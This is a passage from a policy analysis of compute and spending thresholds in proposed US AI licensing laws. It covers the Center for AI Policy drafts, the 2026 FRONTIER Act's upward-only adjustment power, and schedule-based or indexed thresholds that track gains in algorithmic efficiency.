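A lower reporting line would solve more of the problem. If developers had to register runs above 10^23 FLOP, with the monthly tests still beginning at 10^24, the agency would see how capable models in the next tier down were becoming before deciding whether to extend the tests to them. Registration takes little work, but many small companies and universities would have to do it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a 10^23 FLOP run cost about $70,000.

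### Tiers without a number

The 2024 act sets no threshold for systems above high concern. The agency would have 12 months from passage to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying them. A system could therefore be in the top tier for a year and a half before its deployment requirements were set.

The draft lists considerations for the agency, including whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that it is robustly aligned (that it reliably pursues the goals people intend), and whether it is inherently unable to replicate by itself or to help with weapons of mass destruction. None of these depends on training compute, so better training methods would not make them outdated the way they do a FLOP count. The drawback is that almost no current system could pass. Thezvi answered "no" to every question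 on the list, with a footnote for future methods that might provide proofs or a better architecture.

Thezvi also complained that the draft leaves the most important decision, where to set the top tier, for the agency to make later. The agency might set it so low that it stopped ordinary products or so high that it stopped nothing, and Congress would be voting without knowing which. OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar decisions open in their own safety frameworks at the time, but a company that makes a bad choice can rewrite its framework the following month, while an agency has to go through rulemaking again.

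Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI risk, gave compute figures in its 284-page action plan only as examples, because it expected any figure to be out of date soon. The firm had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories for the plan. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the center's draft as corresponding to one part of the plan.

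If a regulator sets the figures, the first threshold reflects the evidence available when the rule is issued. This avoids the error that builds up while a bill waits in Congress, which at *g* = 6 would reach a factor of 36 in two years. But no threshold applies until the agency has been staffed and has finished its first rule. The center's draft avoids that gap for its lower tiers, since 10^24 FLOP would apply from the start, but accepts it for the top tier. This mixture seems better than leaving every figure to the regulator, because an outdated threshold that applies immediately still covers the largest systems and the agency can correct it, while during a gap developers of every size have no duties.

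Another way to keep a compute threshold current is to slow the algorithmic progress that makes it outdated. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. The agreement would also restrict AI research that leads toward superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. If such a restriction held, *g* would fall toward 1 and the thresholds would need little revision.

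Some research would probably evade the restriction, since an algorithm is much easier to hide than ten thousand chips. The gap between the agreement's two thresholds gives some protection. With *g* between 3 and 6, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would still require more than 10^22 for roughly three to four years. During that time, inspectors would at least know about every run that could reach it. A licensing bill could include the same gap without restricting research, by setting its registration threshold 100 times lower than the threshold for costly duties.

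### The 2025 act

In April 2025 the center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe describes it as more Republican-friendly, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

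This makes the thresholds less important. In the 2024 act, a system's tier determined most of what its developer had to do, so a badly placed threshold imposed the wrong duties. In the 2025 act, the threshold mainly determines who needs an audit, and the auditor then judges the particular system. An auditor can take account of a new training method as soon as a developer uses it, without waiting for a new rule. This approach relies heavily on the auditors, and Green-Lowe acknowledges that in today's voluntary audits, many companies let evaluators see only preview versions of a model and the work is often rushed. The act is meant to give auditors more bargaining power, because an audit that failed to satisfy the agency could block a release.

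The threshold also changed from compute to spending, set at $1 billion, and the act exempts developers of narrow AI with limited uses. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run at the old threshold of 10^24 FLOP cost around $700,000, and $1 billion would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The two thresholds aren't exactly comparable, because spending on training covers more than the final run, but the new one is clearly far more generous to developers.

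A spending threshold becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold because hardware gets cheaper as methods improve. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years and *g* is 3, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 18 in two years, with better methods contributing a factor of 9 and cheaper hardware a factor of 2. A capability that cost $1 billion in 2025 would then cost about $56 million in 2027, or about $14 million if *g* is 6.

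How much this matters depends on whether the test counts spending per model or per company. A per-model test would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, since a run of under 10^26 FLOP cost less than $70 million even at the 2024 price. The center's announcement refers to developers who spend less than $1 billion, which suggests a company's total. In that case, the leading laboratories would stay above the threshold as their budgets grew, however efficiently they trained any single model. The act would miss a newcomer that matches last year's best model for a small part of the price, or a company that trains on the outputs of a leading laboratory's model.

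The numbers in the hardware rules would also become outdated. Wholesalers would have to report selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Because chips get faster, the 99 that a wholesaler could sell without reporting would provide more computing power each year. A fixed technical definition of a specialized chip would instead make the rule stricter over time, because ordinary chips would eventually meet the definition, as happened with the export controls on supercomputers.

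A critic of the center's model legislation argued that its fixed compute figures could likewise become too broad or too narrow. The center answered that its rulemaking section already allows for this. The section gives the administrator "full power" to make rules, including the power to "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in one part of the definitions. These include, but are not limited to, the thresholds for high-performance AI chips, major hardware clusters and high-compute developers.

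The clause also states that the power is meant to keep the definitions protective "despite changes in the technical landscape such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency." Few drafters mention efficiency by name. Doing so would help the agency in court, because a company challenging a lower threshold could hardly argue that Congress had not foreseen one.

"Update or modify" covers both raising and lowering a threshold. The stated purpose favors lowering, because a higher threshold never protects people better. An administrator could still raise one by showing that the definition would continue to protect people adequately. The clause only partly answers the critic, because it lets the administrator revise the thresholds but doesn't require a review at any particular time.

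The center's clauses compare as follows.

| What can change | Who changes it | When | In which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP line between low and medium concern (2024 act) | The administrator, by rule | No fixed date | Either, but a court could hardly overturn a stricter line |
| Capability thresholds for high concern (2024 act) | The administrator | Review due every September 1 | Stricter if inadequate; looser only by choice |
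| "At or very near the frontier" (2024 act) | Nobody; it follows the best systems | Continuously | Upward |
| Definition of extremely high concern (2024 act) | The administrator | Within 12 months of passage | No starting point |
| Definitions of AI chips, hardware clusters and high-compute developers | The administrator, by rule | No fixed date | Either, if protection stays adequate |

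## Whether thresholds should fall, rise or move both ways

The Center for AI Policy's drafts make it easier to lower a threshold than to raise it. A bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. The right direction depends on what the law should hold constant as the technology changes.

### How far the answers diverge

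A law aimed at a fixed level of capability needs a threshold that falls by the efficiency factor, *g*, because developers reach that level with less compute each year. A law can instead aim at the leading models of the day with a frontier-relative threshold, which is a fraction of the largest training runs and rises as they grow. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* suggested that thresholds may need to rise to stay focused on the cutting edge.

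A law can also target harm itself. Its threshold may then rise or fall, because harm depends on what a class of models can do, what people know about those models, and how well people can defend themselves.

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP when the largest training run uses 10^27, roughly where David Sacks put the leading models of late 2026. At *g* = 3, the fixed-capability threshold falls to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends a historical trend in which the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or 21-fold over two years. On that trend, a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest run rises to 2.1 × 10^27.

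The harm-based threshold depends on what people learn about risk after it is set. Suppose the drafters chose 10^26 FLOP because they thought danger began there, and two years of testing then show that models trained by the original methods with three times as much compute do no serious harm. If methods had not improved, the regulator could raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26. But methods have improved ninefold, so a model of that ability now takes only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator should therefore lower the threshold, even though testing found less risk than the drafters expected.

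| Aim | What happens in two years (*g* = 3) | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | Methods improve ninefold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Frontier-relative | The largest run grows 21-fold | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Harm | Models 3 times the original size prove safe | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Harm | Models 30 times the original size prove safe | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Harm | Models a third of the original size prove dangerous | 3.7 × 10^24 |

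The harm-based threshold rises only if the level of capability society can safely tolerate grows more than ninefold over the two years, or more than 36-fold at *g* = 6. By the end, the frontier-relative threshold is 190 times as high as the fixed-capability one, or about 760 times as high at *g* = 6.

By then, a model just under the frontier-relative threshold would be as capable as one trained with 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP using the original methods. That is 19 times the compute of the largest run at the start, so the law would exempt models far more capable than any that existed when it passed.

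There is still a reason to follow the frontier, because people understand the newest abilities least. But the center's 2024 draft tracked the frontier by capability, and the most capable models may not be the ones trained with the most compute. A threshold set at a tenth of a 10^27-operation training run would have missed the Claude models that advanced the frontier and that Kaplan put below 10^26 operations.

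### The case for lowering

If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a bioweapon, a later model with the same ability is at least as dangerous even if it was trained with 10^25 FLOP. It may be more dangerous to the public, because more people can afford to build it.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Barnett is considering a ban on training above the threshold, which is much stricter than a licensing law, but one of the arguments applies to both. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. Once such a model exists, governments could hardly verify that its owner had deleted every copy, so a regulator who lowers the threshold after the first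 dangerous model has been trained below it can do little about that model.

The best argument against lowering thresholds is that an ability may be old by the time a small training run can produce it. If anyone has been able to download a model with the same skills for two years, one more such model adds little danger, and imposing duties on its developer adds little safety. This is a good argument if the earlier models were available without restrictions, but it fails if the first developer kept its model on its own servers and blocked requests for help with weapons, because a model trained with less compute that has the same skills but lacks those safeguards is a new danger.

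Lowering thresholds also has a limit. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. One A100 chip, running at full speed for a year, performs about 10^22 operations. If progress continued at *g* = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much compute in about eight years, or in about five at *g* = 6. Long before then, a fixed-capability threshold would cover university laboratories and hobbyists, most of them with no dangerous purpose.

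### The case for raising

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, and the argument for raising it is based mostly on that growth. Sacks wrote in October 2026 that a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to put numbers on this growth. They projected the total compute that the world would devote to AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. Then they divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the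 uncertain inputs. The median forecasts, with the range for 2028 that contained 90% of the runs, were:

| Models caught | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, running total | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

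The table makes the frontier-relative threshold look steadier than it is, because its row counts only each year's new models, while the other rows are cumulative. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives roughly 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 15 near the frontier. The fixed threshold still catches more models every year, but about twice as many as the frontier-relative one, rather than five times as many.

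Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They also warned that their database covers only notable models, such as highly cited or expensive ones, so the medians are probably too low, especially for small models.

So far the forecast for 10^25 looks sound. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that amount and could not rule out 22 more, so a total of 45 by the end of the year was plausible. There is less evidence at 10^26. Only two models on the same list had estimates above that amount, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI marked the Claude estimate as speculative. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario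 and 80 in its aggressive one. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

The forecast of 24 may be too high. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26, and forecasts like these rely on the kind of outside estimates that Kaplan called too high. An exact count is impossible while companies keep most of their compute totals private.

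Kumar and Manning suggested that governments could respond to the growing number of models above the threshold either by excluding some models or by making duties lighter for less risky ones while building up the regulator. A regulator could manage thirty-four new models a year if most of them required only a short report.

A better reason to raise a threshold is that older capabilities have proved manageable. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and few people would now consider its abilities a catastrophic risk. A new model trained with the same compute would still exceed the EU's threshold.

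But that experience concerns GPT-4's abilities, and a model trained with the same compute today is much more capable. At *g* = 3, methods improved about 60-fold between March 2023 and December 2026, so matching GPT-4 would now take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator who was certain that GPT-4 was safe could exempt every model trained with up to that much compute, but would have learned nothing about models trained with 10^25 FLOP today.

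### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a longer draft they had released earlier.

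The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer that trains one would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check its compliance each year. The highest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, only developers in that tier would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices are adequate.

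Section 3(f) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "increase" the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation, but gives the official no power to lower them. The section also requires the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the rest. The official must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation, and the effect on regulated companies.

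These two paragraphs conflict as soon as a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP becomes dangerous. For example, a company might train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and testers might find that it can give a novice effective help with a biological weapon that no public source provides. If that ability took 10^26 FLOP when the law passed, developers would need about ten months at *g* = 3, or six months at *g* = 6, to reach it with 4 × 10^25. Under the criteria, the threshold should then be below 4 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary cannot set it below 10^26.

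A court would probably say that the criteria guide how the official uses the power to increase thresholds and do not create a second power. That reading makes the paragraphs consistent, but it means efficiency gains could only be a reason to leave a threshold unchanged, even if the official found that it was too high.

In the meantime, the requirements for reports and safety frameworks would not apply to the model, because they cover only frontier models. This is true even if its developer is already a frontier developer because of a larger model. A model built on an earlier one could be covered, since the bill adds the earlier model's compute to the total.

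According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but this emergency power would not cover a model below the 10^26 threshold. The government would have to rely on another law.

States might not be able to step in, because Section 9 would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for frontier AI risks. If courts take "frontier AI" to mean models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a state could still regulate the smaller model. If courts read the term more broadly, neither the states nor the federal government could require a report on the smaller model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that this restriction has no expiry date.

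The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also treats old abilities as relevant. It excludes information only if the public can get it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model." A developer therefore could not excuse a model on the grounds that an earlier AI model already gives the same help. By that standard, the lower-compute model in the example is as dangerous as its predecessor, yet the threshold exempts it.

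The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted," and publish the decision with reasons. The official could also use that document to tell Congress that the threshold has become too high. But because reviews can be up to two years apart, the warning could come long after the first model the threshold was meant to cover had fallen below it.

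A change also cannot take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule. Such delays normally give companies time to prepare for new duties, but a change here can only remove duties, so the delay keeps the old ones in place longer. Both the delay and the two-sided criteria would make more sense if the official could also lower the threshold.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could lower the threshold again after raising it. If the Under Secretary raised it to 5 × 10^26 and a dangerous model then appeared that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the official might argue that a new threshold of 2 × 10^26 is still an increase over the quantity that Congress specified. Opponents would answer that it lowers the threshold in force. The drafting makes such disputes harder to settle, since section 3(f) refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered. The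 intended meaning is fairly plain, though, because *l* is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition.

Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" and that regulation should keep pace without undermining American innovation. A power to raise thresholds suits that aim, which is defined relative to the frontier. But Trahan's office describes the same power as a way to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, which is an aim based on harm. Its summary does not explain why the power allows thresholds only to be raised.

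*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post mainly about the new office's lack of money and staff, points out that the office could only raise thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post that otherwise favors the bill, asks the sponsors to reverse the power so that the official could lower the compute threshold instead of raising it.

The House had not acted on these objections by the autumn. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends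 on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### One-way powers

One advantage of letting an official only raise a threshold is that a startup below 10^26 FLOP would know that no regulator could impose the law's duties on its models, and investors could plan on that. Extending a law to people it did not cover is also a bigger step than exempting some of those it did, and many legislators would want to make that decision themselves. An upward-only power is easy to defend for the dollar amounts in the FRONTIER Act, because inflation pushes more companies over a fixed sum every year without making them more dangerous.

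Efficiency gains are instead a reason to lower compute thresholds, but the bill applies the same rule to both kinds of number. Leaving reductions to Congress might work if Congress amended its technology laws every year or two, but it rarely amends them that often.

Reversing the power, as the Canary Institute proposes, would handle the model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would also prevent an agency from correcting its own mistakes. If officials assumed *g* = 6 for two years when the true figure was 3, they would lower a 10^26 threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. They would then be regulating models well below the intended level of ability and could not raise the threshold again. The US controls on supercomputers needed six increases in under ten years, and a downward-only law would have blocked all of them.

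The power to move thresholds in both directions avoids both problems but leaves companies less certain about future thresholds, and a new administration could raise a threshold for political reasons as easily as the previous one had lowered it. The 180-day delay would help by giving newly covered developers time to comply. Drafters who fear one error more than the other can allow moves in both directions but require stronger evidence for the riskier one.

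Some cases don't require moving the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the EU can directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary cover the one dangerous model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP without adding duties for every other developer with a model between that level and 10^26. This would work only if someone tested the model and told the government what they found, which nobody would be required to do below the threshold.

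## Thresholds that adjust automatically

An official who can raise or lower a threshold can do so for political reasons, or leave it unchanged. Automatic adjustment removes that discretion, but the legislature then has to get the formula right in advance, because no official can overrule it when it produces a bad threshold.

### The formulas

Each design uses a rule to calculate a new threshold from an input. In the table, *T*₀ is the threshold when the law takes effect, here 10^26 FLOP, and *t* is the number of years since then.

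| Design | Input | Rule | Example after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The date | *T* = *T*₀ / *g*^*t*, with *g* written into the law | 1.1 × 10^25 if the law sets *g* = 3 |
| Efficiency index | A published estimate of the compute that a reference capability takes now, *C*(*t*), and took at the start, *C*₀ | *T* = *T*₀ × *C*(*t*) / *C*₀ | 2 × 10^25 if the estimate has fallen to a fifth |
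| Fraction of the largest run | The compute of the largest known run, *M* | *T* = *f* × *M* | 5 × 10^26 if *f* is a tenth and *M* has grown from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 |
| Mixed rule | The date, and events such as a discovery or a test result | Move on schedule unless an event changes the course | Depends on the events |

The fixed schedule is the only design that needs no information after the law passes. Nobody can manipulate it, and companies can work out the threshold for any future date. However, the threshold won't reflect anything people learn later.

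In a March 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would move down over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." Yudkowsky gave no rate and didn't name anyone to measure the gains, so the proposal could mean a schedule set in advance or an index tied to measured gains. The stated purpose fits an index better, since a schedule compensates only for the gains its drafters expected.

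### When the assumed rate is wrong

If lawmakers assume an annual efficiency factor of *g*ₐ and the true factor is *g*, the threshold is off by a factor of (*g* / *g*ₐ)^*t* after *t* years.

| Rate in the law | True rate | Error after two years | Error after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 6 | 36 times too high | 7,776 times too high |
| 3 | 6 | 4 times too high | 32 times too high |
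| 4.24 | 6 | 2 times too high | 5.7 times too high |
| 4.24 | 3 | 2 times too low | 5.7 times too low |
| 6 | 3 | 4 times too low | 32 times too low |

Even a schedule with a badly wrong rate does much better than a threshold that never moves. Drafters who know only that *g* is between 3 and 6 can limit the error by choosing 4.24, the square root of 3 × 6, because the threshold would then be off by the same factor whether the true value is 3 or 6.

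If the threshold is 32 times too high, the developer of a model just under it has no duties, even though matching that model with the methods of the law's first year would have taken 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the threshold is 32 times too low, the law covers models far weaker than the legislature had in mind, many of them built by small companies and universities.

American officials once wrote a schedule into a regulation on chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and models. A data-center company from most countries outside a group of close US allies could apply to install chips in a given country up to a cap that rose over time. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), the cap rose from 633 million units of processing performance in early 2025 to 5,064 million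 in 2027, equivalent to going from about 40,000 to about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS set its caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. BIS therefore had to forecast the frontier two years ahead. Its caps tripled in the first year and grew 2.7-fold in the second. If the largest clusters had only doubled each year, the intended 12-month lag would have shrunk to about seven months by early 2027.

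The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how good the forecast was. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct.

### Where a falling threshold meets ordinary hardware

At *g* = 6, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to about 7.7 × 10^22 in four years. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second can do 2.6 × 10^21 in a month at full speed, so about 30 such chips could reach the lowered threshold in a month. At a more realistic half speed, it would take about 60. The computing would cost around $54,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. At *g* = 3, the threshold takes about six and a half years to fall that far.

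A regulator can keep track of the few companies that own ten thousand chips. But thirty chips fit in a university basement, and anyone with a credit card can rent them. If the threshold fell low enough to cover training on thirty chips, a licensing law would depend on thousands of developers knowing about the threshold and coming forward.

Monitoring hardware would not help much either. *The Closing Window* points out that developers may learn to split one training run across several clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller ones, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run produces. But monitoring smaller clusters would mean more inspections of people who are doing nothing dangerous, and a capable adversary might disguise the traffic.

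A schedule that divides the threshold by *g* each year needs a floor, *F*, so that after *t* years *T* = max(*F*, *T*₀ / *g*^*t*). With a floor of 10^23, a threshold that starts at 10^26 stops falling after 6.3 years at *g* = 3 and after 3.9 years at *g* = 6. Models trained with less compute than the floor keep improving after that, so the legislature has roughly that long to find another way of dealing with small but dangerous models. If the law omits a floor, the regulator will probably create one in practice by no longer enforcing the threshold once it falls too low.

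### Indexing to measured efficiency

An index replaces the guess about *g* with a measurement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for a worldwide system that could halt large training runs. When a model reaches a given score on a suite of tests of general ability with less compute than the previous best, the regulator could adjust the threshold, with an expert panel meeting regularly to revise it. For example, if a score used to take 10^26 FLOP and a new model reaches it with 4 × 10^25, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^25.

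They add that the threshold would need a large safety margin, because tests of AI models are still imprecise. The margin also covers delay. The index drops only after someone has trained the more efficient model, and that model was under the old threshold during training. A twofold margin covers about seven and a half months of progress at *g* = 3 and less than five at *g* = 6.

The United States has automatically adjusted its threshold for reporting mergers for two decades. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait before completing it. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at deals worth $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, for changes in gross national product, a measure of national output. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure every January without having to decide whether a change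 is a good idea. The threshold had reached $126.4 million by 2025, but it can also fall, as it did in 2010 and 2021 after recessions reduced output.

The formula compares the latest year's output with output in the year that ended in September 2003. Because it always uses the same base year, a mistake in one year's figure stops affecting the threshold once statisticians correct it. A formula that multiplied last year's threshold by last year's growth would carry each mistake forward. If yearly estimates of *g* were all too low by a factor of 1.5, a threshold calculated that way would be 7.6 times too high after five years.

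An AI law could easily copy the base year, but measuring efficiency would be much harder. National output is measured in dollars, which statisticians can add up, and it combines the activity of so many businesses that none can noticeably move the total. AI capability has no such unit, and an efficiency index would depend on results from a handful of companies, the same ones the threshold regulates, which keep most of their compute totals private.

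Estimates of efficiency growth are also far less precise than those of national output, which revisions usually change by a few percent at most. The 95% interval around Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate runs from *g* = 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, a 10^26 threshold would fall to 3.1 × 10^25 at the low value and 3.6 × 10^24 at the high one, nearly a ninefold difference. Companies whose training compute fell between those two thresholds would have good reason to challenge the estimate on legal and statistical grounds.

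A threshold that adjusts automatically also needs a suitable measure to follow. National output works well for merger thresholds, which are meant to keep the same meaning of "large" as the economy grows. Choosing a measure is harder for an AI licensing law, because the law is concerned with dangerous abilities, which general benchmarks track only loosely.

The most direct way to measure efficiency gains would be to retrain the reference model every year, using the best available methods and as little compute as possible. Developers rarely do this because they gain little from matching an old model. A government laboratory could do it, but at 2024 prices the compute for the first 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, excluding failed attempts. A smaller reference model would be cheaper, but the measurement might be wrong because new methods seem to save a larger share of compute in large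 runs than in small ones.

Someone also has to publish the efficiency figure used in the formula. If the licensing agency calculates it, the agency can choose the benchmarks and so regains much of the discretion the formula was meant to remove. Companies would prefer a figure showing slow progress. An independent group such as Epoch AI has no licenses to grant, but it has to estimate many compute totals from outside the companies. For merger thresholds, the Federal Trade Commission applies a national output figure that the Commerce Department calculates for many purposes. Similarly, a public institute that tests models but issues no permits could use a method fixed in the statute to calculate the efficiency figure, which the licensing agency would then apply.

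### Following the largest run or the best open model

If a threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, the regulator needs to know only the size of that run, but a single company can move the threshold. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, so the law covers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If another company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers the first model, although nothing about it has changed. This happens even if the new model is poor. Using the average of the five largest runs would make such jumps smaller, but the regulator would then need five private figures instead of one.

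The AI Diffusion rule followed a different leader. Besides the chip caps, it required a license to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer doesn't publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. It exempted closed models that were behind the best open-weight model, meaning the best one that anyone can download. In effect, the threshold was

*T* = max(10^26, *N*)

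where *N* is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model with the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that a hostile government would have no incentive to steal a closed model weaker than one it could download. When the rule came out, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold started at 10^26. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), no existing model was above it.

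The rule also provided that *N* "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements," to give exporters certainty, so the threshold could only rise. Suppose a new open-weight model appears, and matching it with published methods takes 3 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the new threshold. A year later, at *g* = 3, new methods could match the same model with 10^26 operations, but the threshold would stay the same. A company could then use those methods to train a closed model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations and export it freely, although it would be as capable as one that took 8.7 × 10^26 the year before. The reason for the exemption, that the model is no better than one already available to everyone, would no longer hold.

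The gap could open even without a delay. BIS noted that closed developers have secret methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Since *N* depended on published methods, a company with better secret methods could stay below *N* and still beat the open model.

*N* was also unknown, because finding it required estimating how much compute a hypothetical training run would use. BIS gave this job to the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) broadly supported the rule but asked for changes to how it defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

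*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That criticism seems too harsh for a rule about theft, since a thief gains little from a model that others give away. It would be fair for a licensing law that used the same formula. If a developer published a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, the formula would exempt closed models up to the same amount of compute, including new ones whose safeguards nobody had checked. A large company could also exempt its own closed models by publishing a slightly weaker one.

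### Mixed rules

Two proposals from online forums combine a rising schedule with a way to stop or reverse it. In 2023 a researcher who posts as davidad proposed two thresholds for training runs. Inspectors would watch any run above the lower threshold and could pause it. Training above the higher one would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an international expert board accepted the safety case and every country in the agreement consented.

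Both thresholds would rise slightly every day to prevent a sudden jump in capability when a pause ended. The board would lower them, by a rapid but formal vote, when researchers discovered a way to train more efficiently. Davidad didn't specify the daily increase. If it were 0.1%, the thresholds would rise by 44% a year before any cuts. With *g* = 3 and a board that offset every efficiency gain, the capability allowed would grow each year as if compute had risen by 44%. If the board offset none, it would grow as if compute had risen 4.3-fold.

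A board would handle a breakthrough like the transformer well, because everyone would notice it and could argue about one number. But many gains are too small to seem worth an emergency vote, even though about 55 improvements of 2% each compound to a factor of three. The board could vote once a year on the total, but it would then be estimating *g*, with all the difficulties of an index. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret. Whenever the board is slow, divided or uninformed, the thresholds keep rising, which favors developers.

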